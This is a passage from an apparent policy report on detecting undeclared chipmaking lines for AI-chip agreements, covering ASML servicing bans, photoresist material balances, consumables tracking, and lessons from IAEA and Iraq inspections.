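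Supporters of a ban on servicing assume that scanners cannot last without their makers. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group linked to a Washington think tank, says that the machines need constant servicing by the engineers who build them, and that ending it could make Huawei's fleet obsolete within a few years. AEI argues that with service the fleet could run indefinitely and undermine every other restriction. If they are right, a ban would shrink both hidden and declared capacity, leaving less for a verifier to find.

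Equipment makers may not be the only ones who can service their machines. In November, *光刻机巨头：就算我们切断维护服务，中国晶圆厂仍能正常运转* (王, 2026) described a public event at which ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, guaranteed that if ASML left, someone else would start servicing its machines at once under another brand. He said that this had already happened with other makers' equipment and that the fabs had kept running. Fouquet didn't name the fabs, but one likely example is YMTC, the flash memory maker, which stayed in business after American equipment makers withdrew their engineers in October 2022. The American makers' tools were mainly for etching, deposition and measurement, though, and a scanner's optics are harder for an outsider to maintain.

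Fouquet is not a neutral source, because up to $9 billion of ASML's sales are at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). 驱动之家's *ASML总裁急了* (2026) goes further, asserting that Nikon, Canon and Chinese companies can all repair such machines or even make them. It offers no evidence, and Canon has never sold an immersion scanner.

Fouquet also argues, according to 王's account, that after delivery the maker learns a machine's true condition by maintaining it, and that a maker that leaves the fab loses "control" of the machine. The first claim is hard to dispute. But maintenance visits help anyone outside ASML only if the company passes on what its engineers learn, which nobody currently requires it to do for this purpose. The engineers also need the owner's permission to enter, and the owner of a hidden scanner has the strongest reason to refuse.

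Both sides' arguments therefore assume that fabs depend on ASML. If fabs cannot maintain their scanners alone, a ban would do real damage, and service records would cover almost every working scanner. Fabs that could easily maintain their own would lose little from a ban and would have no reason to call ASML about a hidden line. Fabs could probably keep most scanners running alone for some years, at lower speed and precision. In that case, a ban's drawbacks would come before its benefits, because ASML's last confirmed locations would be out of date within months, while the machines would take years to decline.

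Under an agreement to declare production lines, supplier states could allow service only for scanners on the declared list, and only if the engineer found the machine at its declared address. This would cut off service to undeclared scanners while still producing records on the declared ones. No one has proposed this in the MATCH debate, which is about slowing China down rather than checking its declarations.

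As of 5 December 2026 the bill had not become law. A House committee voted 36 to 8 in favour of it, according to an unsigned web page, *Bolting the door on China's chipmaking machines*. In July supporters moved to add it and two other China measures to the annual defence policy bill, according to Chow (2026) in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. Reuters' *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure* reports that a later draft dropped some restrictions but kept the countrywide restriction on ASML's immersion machines. The servicing ban seems to have survived in some form, since on 29 November Faisal (2026), in *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act*, still described an end to repairs, software updates and training.

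In late November, Congress was still discussing whether to attach the MATCH Act to the defence act before the session ends (观察者网, *阿斯麦CEO耍心机*, 2026). Dutch opposition has grown since then. The Dutch parliament wrote to US lawmakers (The Hague Insider, *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act*, 2026). Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise" (People's Daily Online, *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction*, 2026) and then announced a direct appeal to Congress (The Hague Insider, *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML*, 5 December 2026).

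### A fab that looks after its own scanners

Suppose the owner of the reference line never calls ASML for service. The line has three immersion scanners, a few engineers who used to work for an equipment maker, and a storeroom of parts. Independent specialists have upgraded ASML scanners in China, so the staffing is plausible.

On the assumptions above, five years of production would wear out about nine pairs of laser chambers, so the storeroom could be small. A country with 300 busy scanners would use around 310 pairs a year. The owner could collect the whole stock by diverting three percent of one year's supply, which is too little for a verifier to notice in national totals. Lenses, stages and sensors fail less predictably, and the simplest precaution is to keep a fourth scanner for parts. That would add another missing machine to the tool ledger, which would make the line somewhat easier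 to detect by counting scanners.

Service records would probably miss this production line, but they could narrow the search. If ASML's engineers have seen 340 of a country's 350 scanners in the past year, a verifier has only ten left to ask about, and the hidden ones should be among them.

A gap in a scanner's service records is more useful evidence when few legitimate scanners have one. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 347 of the 350 scanners are legitimate and three are hidden. If three percent of the legitimate ones have no recent service history, the verifier has about 13 scanners to check, and nearly one in four is hidden. If sanctions then ended ASML's visits to half of the legitimate scanners, those would show the same gap as the hidden ones. The list would grow to about 180, and only one in 60 would be hidden.

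The timing of a gap in service records can help show whether it is innocent. If records stop for every scanner in a fab in the month its owner is sanctioned, the sanctions are the obvious explanation. A gap is more suspicious if it affects only one scanner while others nearby still get regular visits, or if it began when the owner was free to buy service. Parts orders can also help, because a fab that has really retired a machine should stop buying parts for it. These signs are not proof, since some fabs prefer cheaper independent engineers and others train their own staff early because they expect sanctions. The owner of a legitimate machine can settle the matter by showing it to an inspector.

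### Who would have to report

Service records are among the most sensitive documents a chipmaker shares. Pulse counts show how busy a fab is, and lists of faults and settings can help a competitor work out the fab's process. Contracts usually require the equipment maker to keep this information confidential. The five makers did name their largest customers to the House committee, but customers' names reveal much less than their machine logs.

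A verifier could ask for less than the full service records. The state would give ASML its declared list of scanner serial numbers and addresses, and ASML would report only the scanners its engineers had seen that were not on the list or were not at their declared address. If the state had been truthful, the report would be blank, and the verifier would learn nothing about any fab's output or process. Pulse counts could stay on the machines, where inspectors could read them if a dispute arose.

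Even that would need a legal duty, since ASML has little reason to volunteer reports on its own customers. The Netherlands could make reporting a condition of the licences it grants for restricted scanners and parts, or pass a law covering all scanners and parts. The United States could impose a similar duty on Cymer, and Japan on Nikon and Gigaphoton. Records in China are harder to get because China's Data Security Law forbids companies to give data stored in the country to foreign law enforcement bodies without official approval. Many of ASML's work orders there presumably begin with its local staff, so China would have to give that approval as part of the agreement.

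A reporting duty would also lead owners hiding a scanner to avoid ASML, because a verifier could see the record of an engineer's visit. Some owners who have declared all their scanners might avoid ASML too, to protect their trade secrets. The records would be most complete for the years before the duty was announced, so a verifier should ask for those first.

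## Tracing photoresist and other consumables

An owner who maintains a hidden scanner without ASML's help still has to buy photoresist, because every exposure needs a fresh coat. A scanner can run for decades after a single sale, but a working line reorders resist several times a year, and each order gives a verifier another chance to detect the line. But the quantities are small, and most of the resist a fab buys ends up as waste.

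### The material balance

A material balance compares what a fab or a country received with what it says it used:

unaccounted difference = supplies received − declared use − increase in stock

In an invented example, suppliers deliver 34,000 litres of resist to a fab in a year. The fab declares that it used 32,400 litres and that its stock grew by 1,000. The remaining 600 litres could be due to diversion, spillage or measurement error. For a whole country, the verifier would add up imports and domestic production, then subtract the use and stock changes reported by every declared fab. Resist that an undeclared line bought would appear in the suppliers' figures but not in any fab's declaration.

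Materials accounting comes from nuclear safeguards. Baker describes how states declare the amount and location of all their nuclear material and inspectors regularly check those accounts with on-site measurements. Inspectors can measure uranium again after a plant has processed it, but a fab discards most of its resist mixed with solvent, so a verifier would depend more on the fab's own figures.

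### What immersion resist is

Immersion scanners use argon fluoride (ArF) resist, named after the gases in the laser. It is a solution of a compound that releases acid when light strikes it, a little base that keeps the acid from spreading too far, and a polymer. After exposure, the track bakes the wafer, and the acid cuts off the side groups that stop the polymer from dissolving in the developer. The reaction doesn't consume the acid, so one molecule can cut off hundreds of groups, and the resist needs much less light than it otherwise would.

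Dry ArF scanners use similar resists, but immersion grades also have to repel water and keep their acid compounds from leaking into the water under the lens. A fab can't substitute the resist from its older krypton fluoride (KrF) scanners, which use 248 nm light, because that resist's polymer absorbs too much 193 nm light.

To coat a wafer, the track dispenses a millilitre or two of resist onto the centre and spins the wafer until an even film covers it. Most of the liquid flies off the edge. A dry film 100 nm thick on a 30-centimetre wafer contains only about 0.007 millilitres of solids. If the track dispenses 1.5 millilitres of resist that is 4 percent solids, about 12 percent of the solids stay on the wafer and the rest is wasted. These are typical engineering values chosen for illustration, not data from a particular fab. Fabs lose more resist when they flush pipes, change filters and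 run tests.

The amount of resist used per wafer can also change. Wetting the wafer with solvent first helps less resist cover it, and the trade magazine Semiconductor Digest reports that this pre-wetting is more common with a newer type of EUV resist. In December 2024, DIGITIMES reported that Samsung had reduced its use of thick resist in its latest flash memory. A verifier relying on last year's consumption per wafer could therefore mistake lower resist use per wafer for a fall in production, or miss resist that a fab had saved and diverted.

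Resist slowly degrades, even in cold storage. TrendForce's *Japan Rumored to Curb Photoresist Exports as China Targets 40% Self-Sufficiency* (2025) gives high-end resists a shelf life of three to six months, while a columnist in Asia Times says six to 12. Both articles report that SMIC's efficiency fell by about 20 percent when Shin-Etsu, a Japanese supplier, paused deliveries in 2021. This figure is weak evidence that fabs keep small stocks, because Asia Times takes it from a writer using a pseudonym and TrendForce gives no original source.

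### Why orders are informative

A fab chooses a resist for a particular layer and tests it with that layer's mask, exposure, bake and etch. If the fab changes the formula, it has to test again, and a mistake can ruin weeks of wafers. These qualification cycles last several years, according to Tom's Hardware. Laoyaoba, a Chinese chip news site, reported that the Chinese supplier Hengkun had more than 100 products in development, customer testing or volume supply, and that the number in volume supply grew as customers approved them.

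A product code can therefore reveal much about what the buyer makes. If a company that declares only 28 nm chips ordered a formula developed for the lowest wiring layer of a 7 nm process, the verifier could ask why it needs that formula. This clue is weaker if the hidden line uses the same process as a declared 7 nm line and buys through the same company, because the codes would look normal and only the quantity would be too high.

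Photoresist orders can also give early warning. *日本JSR光刻胶交货周期据悉从约三个月延长至四个月* (东方财富网, 1 December 2026) reported that the Japanese supplier JSR now takes about four months to deliver resist, up from three, so its order book would show a new customer months before the first delivery.

### Who sells it

Four Japanese companies, JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, Shin-Etsu and Fujifilm, hold 72.5 percent of the ArF resist market, according to Tom's Hardware. Chinese suppliers hold under 1 percent of the immersion grade. TrendForce's *China Pushes Advanced Photoresist as Xuzhou B&C Targets KrF and ArF* (2026) reports that the same four companies and the American company DuPont hold about 85 percent of the market, apparently for all types of resist. TrendForce's earlier article gives Shin-Etsu and Tokyo Ohka alone about 80 percent, which cannot be true of ArF resist if four companies share 72.5 percent.

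Complete sales records from the four Japanese companies would still leave out more than a quarter of the world's ArF market. A verifier would also need records from DuPont, South Korean makers and Sumitomo Chemical, which Mizuho Bank lists among Japan's resist makers. Japan's government is well placed to ask for JSR's records because a state-backed fund owns the company, though DIGITIMES reported in November that the fund was preparing to sell JSR to Mitsui Chemicals.

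A photoresist maker may not know which fab uses its resist if it sells through a distributor. Hengkun, besides making its own products, imports foreign lithography materials, deposition chemicals and gases and sells them to Chinese fabs. A Japanese company's records might show only the sale to such a distributor, so the verifier would need the distributor's sales records too.

### Export controls and customs figures

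Rumours of a Japanese embargo have circulated for a year, but the public record does not show that Japan has put immersion resist on its export control list. In November 2025, posts on Chinese social media claimed that Canon, Nikon and Mitsubishi Chemical had stopped shipping resist to China. Asia Times pointed out that Canon and Nikon do not make resist and Mitsubishi Chemical makes only a raw material for it. Stock speculators appeared to have spread the story. TrendForce passed on another possible explanation, that Shin-Etsu had too little KrF capacity and had limited supplies to smaller Chinese fabs. Asia Business Daily's *The Worst-Case Scenario China Feared* (2025) nevertheless reported that Japan had in effect halted shipments.

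Two sources on Japan's export controls do not support the claim that Japan added ArF and EUV resists to its control list in November 2025 and extended the approval time from 30 to 90 days. *三大利好共振！光刻胶概念集体走强* (2026), published by a Chinese finance portal, repeats this claim. *Cabinet Decision on the Cabinet Order to Partially Amend the Export Trade* (2025), from Japan's economy ministry (METI), lists peptide synthesisers, certain alloy powders and modules containing programmable chips, but no resist. *Japan's Semiconductor Export Controls Explained* (Hamamoto, 2026) reviews the rules up to 6 November 2026 and also lists no control on resist. According to Asia Business Daily, Japan did tighten licensing in 2025 for the technology behind EUV resist.

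Japan could stop a shipment without changing the list. Hamamoto explains that under Japan's catch-all rules, the ministry can notify an exporter that a particular sale needs a licence. Such notices could slow deliveries to some fabs without a public announcement.

In June 2026 there was a new rumour that four Japanese suppliers were refusing all new Chinese orders. *大陸不是南韓* (2026), a commentary on a Taiwanese news site, found no source for it other than self-published media. It also cites Chinese customs data showing that 21,100 tonnes of resist arrived from Japan between January and May, slightly more than in the same months of 2025. The commentary argues that the growth was in cheaper grades and that new ArF orders had almost stopped, but it gives no figures for this. SMIC still ran close to full capacity in the second quarter, which would have been difficult after months without fresh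 ArF resist.

The customs figure is too broad for a material balance. It works out at about 51,000 tonnes a year, while 东方财富网 cites a forecast of 8.1 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion) for China's whole semiconductor resist market in 2026. If all that tonnage were semiconductor resist, its average price would be about $24 a kilogram. EUV resist cost about $1,460 a litre in 2021, based on sales figures in Semiconductor Digest, and a litre weighs roughly a kilogram. The customs category therefore probably includes a great deal of cheaper material, such as resist for display panels and circuit boards.

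Export licensing could produce much better data. In 2019 Japan began requiring licences for exports of resist and two other chemicals to South Korea, a measure it lifted in 2023. Japan used the requirement to put pressure on South Korea, but a government could also approve every application and record the buyers, grades and quantities.

### How much the reference line would use

The reference line starts 60,000 wafers a year and coats each one with immersion resist 40 times. If each coating takes 1.5 millilitres, the line needs:

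60,000 × 40 × 1.5 millilitres = 3,600 litres a year

A national fleet of 300 immersion scanners, in productive use 60 percent of the time, would make about 434 million exposures and consume about 650,000 litres. The hidden line would add 0.55 percent to that total, or 0.83 percent if the fleet were in use 40 percent of the time. These shares do not depend on the assumed 1.5 millilitres per coating, as long as the hidden line and the declared fabs use the same amount.

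Market figures provide a rough check on the total. If we guess that immersion resist makes up half of China's $1.2 billion market, 650,000 litres would cost about $920 a litre, which is plausible for a product a generation older than EUV resist. At that price, the reference line would spend about $3.3 million a year on resist, a small fraction of the price of one scanner.

The quantity is also small enough to store, which weakens the usual claim that nobody can stockpile resist. Six months' supply for the reference line would fill fewer than 500 one-gallon bottles, which could fit in a single cold room. The owner would still have to replace the stock at least once a year, or perhaps slightly less often if the line could tolerate more defects from old resist. Even a minor supplier could make enough. TrendForce reports that the Chinese company Nata has capacity for 50 tonnes of ArF resist a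 year, about 14 times what the line needs, though capacity alone does not show that the resist is good enough for 7 nm.

### Accounts by supplier, site and bottle

The same 3,600 litres would be easier to notice in a smaller account.

| Account | Normal use a year | What the hidden line would add |
|---|---|---|
| Whole country, 300 scanners | 650,000 litres | 0.55% |
| One supplier with a quarter of national sales | 163,000 litres | 2.2% |
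| One 7 nm site starting 45,000 wafers a month | 32,400 litres | 11% |
| One 28 nm site starting 30,000 wafers a month | 5,400 litres | 67% |

These illustrative calculations assume that the hidden line buys all its resist from one supplier or through one site. The 28 nm site uses immersion resist 10 times per wafer. An owner who knew how the accounts worked would spread the purchases over several suppliers and sites, and would prefer large 7 nm fabs to small 28 nm ones. But each extra site would add people who knew about the purchases.

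An owner could also overstate how much photoresist a declared fab uses and divert the difference to an undeclared line, without buying more than the declared fab appears to need. If the 7 nm site in the table declared 1.5 millilitres per coating but used only 1.33, it would have 3,600 litres a year left over, enough for the whole reference line. Inspectors could check the real amount by weighing a bottle before and after a few hundred coatings. They would also want to see the track's stored settings and old logs, because the fab could easily increase the amount during the test.

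Counting bottles would avoid much of this trouble. Suppliers ship resist in numbered batches, and tracks commonly scan a barcode on each bottle to prevent loading the wrong one. The reference line would use about 950 one-gallon bottles a year, or fewer than three a day. If every bottle had its own serial number, a verifier could compare the supplier's shipping list with the scan logs of the declared tracks. Any bottle delivered to a declared fab but not loaded into one of its tracks should be in the cold store or on a disposal record.

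Disposal is the weak point because resist expires and every fab throws some away. An owner could write off good bottles as expired and send them to the hidden line. Inspectors would need to see the sealed bottles before disposal, much as they would watch a scanner being scrapped. An owner could also scan a bottle at a declared track and pour out half of it to use elsewhere, though exposing resist to air and dust risks spoiling wafers. Fabs would guard bottle records as closely as service records.

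### Which other supplies are worth tracking

A consumable is most useful to a verifier if it is needed only for advanced chips, few companies make it, and buyers cannot store it for long. The ratings below are judgements based on those three tests.

| Supply | Specific to advanced chips? | Few suppliers? | Hard to store? | Worth tracking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion resist | Partly; 28 nm and DRAM lines use it too | Yes | Yes | Yes |
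| Deposition precursors | A few are | For the purest grades | Some are | Selected ones |
| Polishing slurry | Some formulas are | Fairly few | Somewhat | As a second check |
| Silicon wafers | No | Fairly few | No | Mainly at declared fabs |
| Etch and cleaning gases | Mostly not | No | No | No |
| Neon | No | No | No | No |

Precursors are the gases or volatile liquids that deposition tools turn into solid films. The best ones to trace are the compounds, such as aminosilanes, that fabs use to deposit spacers one atomic layer at a time, though DRAM makers also buy them.

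Dichlorosilane, a more common precursor, would be a poor material to trace. Chan and Yamaguchi (2026) report in *Japan protests as China slaps new measures against its exports* that since 8 September importers of the Japanese product have had to pay Chinese customs a deposit of up to 99.2 percent while an anti-dumping investigation continues. Both logic and memory makers use the chemical, and the world market is highly competitive, although Japan leads in the ultrapure grade. According to DW, Beijing complained that rising imports and a 31 percent fall in prices had hurt Chinese manufacturers. A hidden production line could therefore try to buy from those manufacturers to stay out of Japanese records, and the deposit gives every Chinese fab a reason to buy from them too.

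Polishing slurry is a suspension of fine abrasive particles in water, with chemicals chosen for the metal or insulator the fab wants to flatten. Like resist, it needs testing for each step, and its particles clump with age. Slurry is mostly water, so a fab needs regular bulk deliveries. A mismatch between the amount of slurry and the number of declared wafers would support other evidence, but many kinds of chip use similar formulas.

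Silicon wafers are more useful for checking a declared fab than for finding an undeclared one. Every chip needs a wafer, and five companies make most of the world's supply, but a blank wafer for an AI processor looks much like one for a memory chip and keeps for years in a sealed box. The reference line would also need only 1.4 percent as many wafers as CXMT alone may be using by the end of 2026. Inside a declared fab, inspectors could look for unreported production by comparing the wafers that went in with those that came out, since wafers usually carry engraved serial numbers.

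Nitrogen trifluoride, which fabs use to clean deposition chambers, fails all three tests. Nata planned to add 2,000 tonnes of annual capacity, according to its 2021 share prospectus. Assuming the reference line used half a kilogram per wafer, it would need 30 tonnes a year, or 1.5 percent of that expansion. Neon, which makes up most of the gas in a scanner's laser, also fails all three. Every deep ultraviolet laser for chipmaking needs it, Chinese steelworks can separate it from air, and it does not degrade in storage.

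### Looking for fluorinated gases in the air

Some of a fab's fluorinated gases escape through its exhaust, stay in the atmosphere for centuries and have almost no natural sources. Scientists in another country can therefore measure them without help from a supplier or the host state. A monitoring station samples the air many times a day and records concentrations in parts per trillion. When the wind blows from an industrial region, concentrations rise above the background. Researchers use a weather model to trace the air back over the preceding days and calculate which map of emissions best explains the peaks.

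The Gosan station, on the South Korean island of Jeju, is well placed to sample air from eastern China. *Inverse modelling of CF4 and NF3 emissions in East Asia* (Arnold, Manning and colleagues, 2018) used the station's measurements from 2008 to 2015 to estimate that South Korea, which has large chip and display industries, emitted about 600 ± 70 tonnes of nitrogen trifluoride in 2015. The paper put China's emissions of carbon tetrafluoride, an etching gas that aluminium smelters also emit, at 4,300 ± 2,700 tonnes.

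Atmospheric monitoring has exposed undeclared industrial activity before. In *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (2019), Rigby, Park and colleagues used data from Gosan and a Japanese station to show that eastern China's annual emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas once common in insulating foam, had risen by about 7,000 tonnes. They traced the increase mainly to Shandong and Hebei. Together, these provinces are larger than Italy, and the study did not identify individual factories.

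A single fab would emit far too little nitrogen trifluoride to detect at Gosan. Modern cleaning systems break down nearly all the gas they use. If 2 percent of the 30 tonnes the reference line uses each year escaped, the line would emit 0.6 tonnes a year. That is a thousandth of South Korea's estimated emissions in 2015 and less than a hundredth of the uncertainty in that estimate. A scrubber on the exhaust could remove most of what escaped. Display and solar panel factories also release the gas. Gosan also receives much less air from Shenzhen, in the far south, than from the provinces around the Yellow Sea.

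Measurements taken close to a building could be much more sensitive. A van carrying a gas analyser might detect a plume a few kilometres downwind, and the mixture of gases could help distinguish a fab from a warehouse. But the verifier would need a suspect site and permission to drive near it, and could not tell from the gases alone whether the fab was making AI processors or memory.

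## When a discrepancy is evidence of a hidden line

A material balance for photoresist would almost never be exactly zero, even in a country with no hidden production line. Pumps dispense slightly more or less than their settings, fabs misjudge how much they discard, and a supplier may book a December delivery in January. A verifier therefore has to decide how large a difference needs an explanation. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, has faced this problem since the 1970s.

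### The smallest loss an account can reveal

Nuclear inspectors call a discrepancy in the accounts "material unaccounted for". They estimate its standard error, which is how far measurement error alone would typically move it from zero. According to the IAEA's safeguards glossary, evaluators traditionally assume that these discrepancies follow a bell curve, and they treat one as significant if it is more than two or three standard errors from zero.

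Any such threshold can produce a false alarm, where the difference exceeds the threshold although nothing is missing, or a missed diversion, where material is missing but the difference stays below the threshold. Raising the threshold makes false alarms rarer and missed diversions more common. The detection probability is the chance that the difference exceeds the threshold when material is missing, and it grows with the size of the loss.

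Suppose a verifier accepts a 5 percent chance of a false alarm each year. On a bell curve, 5 percent of results lie more than 1.645 standard errors above the average, so the threshold goes there. A real loss shifts the whole curve upwards. To set off the alarm 95 percent of the time, the loss has to push the average another 1.645 standard errors past the threshold, so that only the lowest 5 percent of results still fall short:

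smallest detectable loss = (1.645 + 1.645) × standard error ≈ 3.3 × standard error

*Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman 2005) describes how the IAEA once used this formula to estimate what accounting could detect at a nuclear plant. The formula works equally well for resist. On the earlier estimate, a country with 300 busy immersion scanners uses about 650,000 litres of resist a year. If the standard error is 1 percent, or 6,500 litres, the smallest detectable loss is about 21,000 litres, enough for six reference lines.

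The next table applies the same illustrative 1 percent error to three possible thresholds.

| Alarm threshold | Litres missing | Chance of a false alarm each year | Chance of detecting one reference line | Chance of detecting six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.645 standard errors | 10,700 | 5% | 14% | 95% |
| 2 standard errors | 13,000 | 2.3% | 7% | 91% |
| 3 standard errors | 19,500 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 63% |

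Even an error of 1 percent may be optimistic. That was the IAEA's standard for plants that extract plutonium from used reactor fuel, where operators measure the material going in and coming out, but a fab throws most of its resist away. With an error of 3 percent, the smallest detectable loss would be about 64,000 litres, enough to supply 18 reference lines.

Large nuclear plants have the same difficulty. Lyman cites Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who calculated that the smallest detectable loss at Japan's Rokkasho plant was 246 kilograms of plutonium, assuming a 1 percent error and one stocktaking a year. The IAEA's goal was to detect a loss of 8 kilograms, roughly enough for one bomb. No agreement defines an equivalent amount for AI chips. A treaty would have to settle what size of hidden line matters before anyone could judge whether its accounts were accurate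 enough to detect one.

Whether errors are random or systematic matters as much as their size. Random errors vary between measurements and partly cancel out. Suppose the country has 20 equal sites, each using 32,500 litres with its own independent 1 percent error. The national standard error is then about 1,450 litres, and the smallest detectable loss falls to about 4,800 litres, or 1.3 reference lines. Systematic errors bias every measurement in the same direction. If all 20 sites use the same model of coater track, and it dispenses 1 percent more than it reports, the errors add up to the full 6,500 litres and recur every year. Inspectors could correct much of this by weighing bottles at a few of the tracks.

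### Counting machines instead of litres

Whole machines can be counted exactly, unlike bulk materials. The US Department of Energy's *Material Unaccounted For* explains that the difference between recorded and physical inventory should be zero for material that a plant handles as separate items, and that any other result needs investigation. If a scanner's serial number appears in ASML's deliveries but not in the state's declaration, that one mismatch is enough to justify an investigation, though the machine may turn out to be in storage or in pieces.

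A state could also declare machines that are no longer where it says they are. Suppose it lists 300 scanners at known fabs but has moved three of them to a hidden line. Inspectors do not need to check all 300 to have a good chance of noticing. The IAEA's formula for choosing a sample is:

items to check = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

N is the number of declared items, D is the number missing, and β is the chance inspectors will accept of overlooking all the missing items. The IAEA commonly aims for a detection probability of 20, 50 or 90 percent. With three scanners missing out of 300, inspectors would have to check 22, 62 or 161 machines, respectively.

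The formula assumes that inspectors pick machines at random from the whole country. Picking half the fabs and checking every scanner in them would be cheaper, but if all three missing machines came from one fab, the chance of detection would be only 50 percent.

The IAEA sometimes inspects several plants at once so that operators cannot lend each other material between visits. Scanners are too hard to move between inspections, but a fab could easily borrow a few hundred bottles of resist from a neighbour.

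### Seventeen tonnes of growth medium

Inspectors in Iraq used suppliers' records to expose a hidden biological weapons programme. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to give up its weapons of mass destruction and long-range missiles, and a Special Commission checked whether it had. Iraq admitted only to a biological research programme with ten staff. But it had bought a large amount of growth medium, the nutrient mixture in which laboratories grow bacteria. Hospitals need small amounts to diagnose infections, while a weapons plant can use it to grow anthrax.

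The UN Security Council's *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995) gives the commission's figures from April 1995. Iraq had imported nearly 39 tonnes of medium in 1988, although its hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year. The imports would have supplied the hospitals for about 195 years, but the manufacturer guaranteed the medium for only four or five. Inspectors found some 22 tonnes still in storage, and the missing 17 tonnes would have supplied the hospitals for 85 years.

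The packaging and types of growth medium Iraq ordered were also odd. Growth medium spoils quickly once opened, so hospitals normally buy it in packs of a kilogram or less, but Iraq's came in drums of 25 to 100 kilograms. The order left out the types hospitals use most and included types suitable for growing anthrax and botulinum. The product codes on a fab's resist orders could give the same kind of clue.

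Iraq said the purchase was a one-off mistake and that rioters had destroyed the missing medium and the paperwork after the medium went out to hospitals. The commission pointed out that Iraq had never resupplied those hospitals, although it had tonnes of the same medium in good condition. The commission also had evidence of further purchases in 1989 and 1990. Iraq produced documents to support its story and later admitted that it had "recreated" them.

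The inspectors relied heavily on information from outside Iraq. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the commission tried to draw up a material balance of Iraq's equipment and growth medium in autumn 1994, and this made it more suspicious of a factory called Al Hakam. In December it asked several governments for sales data. The news agency JTA, relaying a newspaper report, says that Israel supplied records showing that the British company Oxoid had sold 10 tonnes of growth medium. On 1 July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had run an offensive programme and produced biological agents.

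Accounting was only partly responsible for what followed. The commission reported in October, in a second UN Security Council *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995), that Iraq denied having put the agents into weapons until after Hussein Kamel, a general who had run its weapons programmes, fled to Jordan in August. Iraq then admitted to filling 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads. The commission also suspected that Iraq had adjusted its July figures for agent production and medium consumption so that the missing tonnes would seem accounted for. A fab could do the same by overstating how much resist it uses.

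A count of whole items can balance even when the declaration behind it is false. In April the commission believed it had accounted for all 819 Scud missiles that Iraq had imported. By October it had learned that Iraq had secretly destroyed only 83 missiles in 1991, not the 89 it had declared. Iraq had inflated the number to hide that it was making its own engines. A state's claim that it dismantled its missing scanners years ago, with no inspector present, deserves similar caution.

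### What safeguards missed before 1991

Iraq's nuclear programme shows how little a correct account of declared material can reveal. Before the Gulf War, the IAEA visited the Tuwaitha research centre twice a year. The inspected facilities occupied not much more than a quarter of the site, according to *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992). A speaker in an interview published by PNNL, an American national laboratory, recalls that the visits took place in April and November, so Iraq could use even the inspected buildings for something else in between.

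When inspectors returned in May 1991, they soon located most of the declared material. In July Iraq disclosed nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that it had never reported to the IAEA. Some had come from Brazil, Niger and Portugal, and Iraq had extracted some from its own ores. Sales records in the three exporting countries might have revealed the imported uranium but not the rest.

Iraq declared a site at Tarmiya as a transformer factory, but inspectors noticed that its huge electricity supply did not fit that use. The site was a plant for enriching uranium with large magnets, a method that some observers called obsolete because the United States had abandoned it decades earlier. A verifier who watched only EUV scanners would also be discounting older technology, and could miss a 7 nm line built with immersion machines.

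According to the Arms Control Association's *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences*, the IAEA's members affirmed between 1991 and 1993 that inspections should establish whether a state's declaration was complete as well as correct. The IAEA's *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (1997), usually called the Additional Protocol, then gave inspectors more information and access. States that adopt it report the identity, quantity, export date and intended location in the receiving country of all listed nuclear equipment they export. The IAEA can ask the importing state to confirm these details. Goodman and Stern (2023), in *Updating the Annexes to the IAEA Additional Protocol*, explain that the IAEA uses this information to judge whether declarations are consistent and complete.

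This is the closest existing model for a tool ledger. States report each quarter's exports up to 60 days after the quarter ends, so a scanner shipped on 1 January might not appear until the end of May. ASML could report faster because it sells so few immersion scanners.

### Why chips are a harder case

Most of what a fab buys has large lawful uses. Iraq's missing growth medium equalled 85 years of hospital consumption, so the commission could have badly misjudged how much hospitals used and still reached the same conclusion. The resist for the reference line equals only about two days of national consumption, and no plausible improvement in record-keeping would make that as conspicuous as Iraq's 39-tonne order. A closer parallel would be a company that orders immersion resist but has declared no immersion scanners, because it should have no lawful use for the resist.

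Inspectors in Iraq also had exceptional powers. The country had lost a war and was under sanctions, and the commission had its own helicopters and surveillance aircraft. The commission could spend months pressing for an answer about growth medium. A state that joins a chip agreement voluntarily would be unlikely to accept similar powers, and could threaten to leave.

Nuclear work also leaves more distinctive traces than chipmaking. The Additional Protocol lets the IAEA seek access to any location it specifies to collect environmental samples, and uranium particles on a wall can show what a plant has been doing. Inspectors have no similar swab test for AI chips, because a memory fab uses many of the same chemicals. They would need to see the tools, masks or wafers, which fabs are far more reluctant to reveal than dust samples.

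### Combining the records

The UN commission wrote in April 1995 that no single element of its monitoring system would be enough to provide confidence. Wasil and colleagues make the same point about AI agreements, comparing verification methods to slices of Swiss cheese whose holes do not line up. Putting numbers on the idea requires odds, which are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false. A 5 percent chance is odds of 1 to 19. Each new piece of evidence changes the odds as follows:

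new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if there is a hidden line ÷ chance of the evidence if there is none)

In the example below, a verifier initially thinks there is a 5 percent chance of a hidden line, then finds three discrepancies. The percentages for resist come from the calculation above, with its 1 percent error. All the others are invented.

| Evidence | Chance if there is a hidden line | Chance if there is none | Odds multiply by | New odds | Probability of a hidden line |
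|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting judgement | – | – | – | 1 to 19 | 5% |
| Three scanners missing from the declaration | 80% | 20% | 4 | 4 to 19 | 17% |
| More laser chambers bought than the declared scanners can have used | 50% | 10% | 5 | 20 to 19 | 51% |
| National resist balance over the alarm threshold | 14% | 5% | 2.8 | 56 to 19 | 75% |

None of the three discrepancies would be convincing alone. Together they put the probability of a hidden line at 75 percent, which is still far too low to justify an accusation. The resist alarm is the weakest evidence of the three. If the resist account had stayed below the threshold, that would have been even weaker evidence against a hidden line, lowering the probability only from 51 to 49 percent.

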